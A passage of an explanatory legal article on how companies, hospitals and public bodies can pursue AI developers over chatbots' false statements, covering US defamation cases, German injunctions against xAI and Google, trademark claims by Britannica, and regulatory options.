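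That reasoning fits Walters's case better than Wolf River's. The journalist in Walters's case had a link to the real complaint and specific warnings about the answer. A homeowner looking up a solar company sees a confidently worded summary above the search results, with at most a general notice that AI makes mistakes. Experiments have found that such notices change people's behaviour very little, so a court that treated them as decisive would be assuming that Google's users are far more cautious than they are.

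In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court declined to dismiss a case on the basis of disclaimers. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 answers from its AI, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers, but the judge said the court could not yet tell which warnings had appeared to which users. The July 2026 ruling only lets the case continue. At this stage the judge had to take Starbuck's allegations as true and ask whether he could possibly win.

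#### Publication

A statement counts as published once someone other than its subject has received it. This is rarely in doubt for a newspaper, but a chatbot's answer may have only one reader. If a hospital's own staff ask ChatGPT about the hospital and it falsely reports an outbreak, that answer probably doesn't count as published. The hospital needs a patient who saw the claim and will testify, and patients who go elsewhere without saying why are hard to find. Wolf River has potential witnesses because its customers told it why they were cancelling.

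Starbuck relied partly on Google's AI for this evidence. He alleges that it said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was accusing the AI of constantly making things up while asking the court to believe this answer. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was at least possible. But Google's objection is strong, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it has told other people, and the number could easily be another hallucination.

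Since an assistant's answers vary, an institution also has to prove what the answer was. Hung, writing for the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to save the full answer, the exact question, the time and the name of the assistant.

#### Fault

The lack of a human author matters most when a plaintiff has to prove fault. A private company that sues usually has to show at least negligence, meaning the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. But no one at the developer reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so nobody there has any belief about it.

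Walters failed on both standards. He argued that OpenAI was at fault because it knew ChatGPT could make things up. The court answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. OpenAI had presented evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors, while Walters had offered none about what a reasonable developer would have done.

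AEI argues that this outcome encourages all AI companies to reduce false answers. It may encourage those that lag behind, since they couldn't use OpenAI's defence. But if courts measure each developer against the others, the standard will be low whenever the whole industry is careless.

Reporting a particular false claim to the developer can strengthen an institution's case if the assistant repeats it, because people at the company can then know about the claim and the repetition looks less like an accident. Walters never asked for a correction, and according to ABA Journal this ruled out punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish a defendant. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 answers in his case date from 14 August or later. Adams held that the letters could support a finding of malice, although the court had not seen them. Starbuck will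 still have to prove that the people responsible for the AI's answers acted with malice, because the company's collective knowledge is not enough.

Notice is harder to apply to a model than to a newspaper article, because a model may still repeat the false claim occasionally after a fix. A developer that tried to fix the error and only partly succeeded has a much better excuse than one that did nothing.

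#### Damage

Some states presume harm from certain kinds of statement, such as an accusation that a company cheats its customers, but Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires evidence of harm. Starbuck's claim met that requirement at this early stage because he described his fear and distress. A hospital or a solar company can't feel distress, so it would need to show lost patients, contracts or income. English law also requires companies that trade for profit to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

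The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River's case much stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses. Few hospitals could produce such evidence, because when a patient never books an appointment, there is no cancellation to document the loss.

### Why organisations have done better in Germany

German courts have sided with organisations more readily, mainly because the organisations asked for injunctions, which order the defendant to stop making a claim, rather than damages, which compensate the victim for harm already done. A German court can grant an injunction without finding fault, so it needn't ask what anybody at the developer knew. It must find an unlawful statement, a defendant who is answerable for it, and a risk that the defendant will repeat it. A defendant that disobeys can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach,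 but the money goes to the state. To get compensation, the organisation would have to prove fault and loss, much as in the United States.

In an early case involving ordinary software, the regional court in Kiel ruled in February 2024 against a business information website that automatically collected notices from official registers. Its software had matched a notice to the wrong company, and the site reported that a healthy firm was about to lose its registration for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results.

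In August 2025 Grok replied to a post on X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Hamburg's regional court banned Grok's developer, xAI, from repeating the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account, and that it did not matter that an AI had written it. The court also thought users would give Grok's posts special weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. The Georgia court had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from ChatGPT's warnings.

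The Hamburg decision hardly tested the arguments, however. German law requires the speaker to show that a damaging factual claim is true, and xAI submitted nothing to support this one.

#### The Munich ruling

Google did defend itself in a case in Munich. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for the online shop of two related publishers and added the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It then described how the alleged scam worked and what victims should do. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and that warning did not mention the publishers.

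The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable. Google had argued that it was merely displaying other people's information, for which a search engine is liable only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If Google weren't liable for those claims, the publishers could sue nobody, since no website had made them. The same argument would apply to most hallucinations.

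Google also argued that readers could check the links. In the court's view, readers have no reason to check a summary that makes sense by itself, and a summary that everybody had to check would be of little use. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked citations, which supports the court.

In the Munich case, the lack of a human author weakened Google's claim to free speech, because an algorithm produced the summary and it did not express anybody's convictions. In the United States, the lack of a human author can help the defendant, because it makes malice hard to prove.

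The publishers did not win on every point. The court refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. A German hospital would probably have similar trouble with a claim about an invented eye clinic, because the claim does no obvious harm to its reputation.

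By the time of the judgment, Google's summaries had changed and now included a warning not to confuse the publishers' shop with the dubious company. The court imposed the ban anyway, because the old claims could return and Google had not formally promised to stop them. But the publishers can only check whether Google is obeying by continuing to run searches themselves.

The ruling may be overturned. Google considers the errors narrow and specific and plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. A similar ruling would be hard to win in the United States, where courts rarely forbid speech in advance. An American company in the publishers' position would mostly have to sue for damages, which would require proving fault.

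### Objecting to invented content under one's own name

Some of what an assistant invents wrongly carries an institution's name but does little harm to its reputation. Trademark law may cover a few of these cases. It protects people from confusion about who made or approved something, so the institution doesn't have to prove that the words were insulting or that anybody acted with malice.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary publisher, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in New York in September 2025. Much of the complaint concerns copying, but Britannica (2025) also alleges that Perplexity violates its trademarks by generating made-up content. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration* explains that logos and lists of sources beside an answer can imply that Britannica endorses the answer, even if the content is wrong or came from elsewhere.

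About six months later, the two publishers also sued OpenAI. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* describes two trademark claims over ChatGPT's hallucinations and undisclosed omissions: false designation of origin (misleading people about where something comes from) and dilution (weakening a famous mark).

Neither case seems to have produced a ruling on these claims. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss one part of the lawsuit, the copyright claim over its answers. Perplexity argued that users, not the company, are responsible for any copying in those answers. Britannica opposed the request three weeks later, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025).

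If the theory succeeds, it would fit errors such as Gemini's false account of NHS advice on vaping or the views it wrongly attributed to CBC News. The NHS or CBC would not have to show that the answers made it look bad, only that they made readers think the words were its own. But an AI company, like a newspaper, may use a hospital's name to talk about the hospital, so the hospital would have to show that readers were likely to believe it had written or approved the text. Only owners of nationally famous marks can bring a dilution claim, which excludes nearly every local hospital.

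### Public bodies and regulators

Governments often can't sue for defamation. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that Derbyshire County Council could not sue a newspaper for libel, because elected bodies must be open to criticism and the fear of a lawsuit would discourage it. American courts take much the same view. An official can still sue over a false claim about them personally, and a private hospital can sue where a public one may not be able to. German law gives public bodies somewhat more protection.

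The rule that public bodies can't sue for defamation exists to protect critics. Although a chatbot that invents a scandal at the tax office isn't criticising anyone, a council that could sue over false AI answers could also threaten to sue over true ones it disliked. A cautious developer might then make its assistant avoid saying anything unfavourable about councils, which would be worse for citizens than an occasional false claim.

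Regulators can act without a lawsuit from the institution, but European rules fit these errors poorly. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but it covers only people, so LG München I held that it did not apply to the publishers. The court also noted that the only remedy the EU's AI Act adds to any others is a complaint to a supervisory authority.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks to public health and elections. A false voting date shown in summaries across a country might count as such a risk, but a wrong phone number for one clinic would not. Fines for violations can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

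Competition regulators have taken the most direct interest in AI search summaries, mainly because of how Google uses publishers' content. The European Commission opened an investigation into this in December 2025, and six months later Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that publishers can opt out of AI Overviews. Neither step gives a hospital or a tax office a way to have a false sentence removed. A deadline for dealing with institutions' complaints would help more. In Munich, Google took 22 days to respond to the publishers' complaint with a request for more information.

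### Whether a ruling changes whom people blame

A court can hold Google liable for a false claim about a company without changing what the public thinks of that company. It is unclear whether anybody has tested this. A ruling could be more persuasive than the company's own denial, because the court has no stake. The ruling can also establish who had the duty and the ability to prevent the error, both of which matter in Malle's path model.

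The main obstacle is that rulings come late and reach few of the people who saw the error. Customers who left Wolf River in 2024 have had plenty of time to buy panels elsewhere. The Munich publishers got their injunction four months after the first false summary, which is quick for a court. But the injunction only forbids Google to repeat the claims, and does not require Google to tell earlier readers that the claims were false.

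In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors divided fault differently after a legal instruction. But the researchers had asked them to divide it again, so the result doesn't show how people would react to reading about a judgment in the news.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people a false AI claim about a company, then telling some of them that a court had held the developer liable and others that it had dismissed the company's case. The second group's reaction would matter just as much, because readers may take a dismissal as proof that the claim was true, even though a court can dismiss a case for lack of evidence of negligence, as the one in Georgia did.
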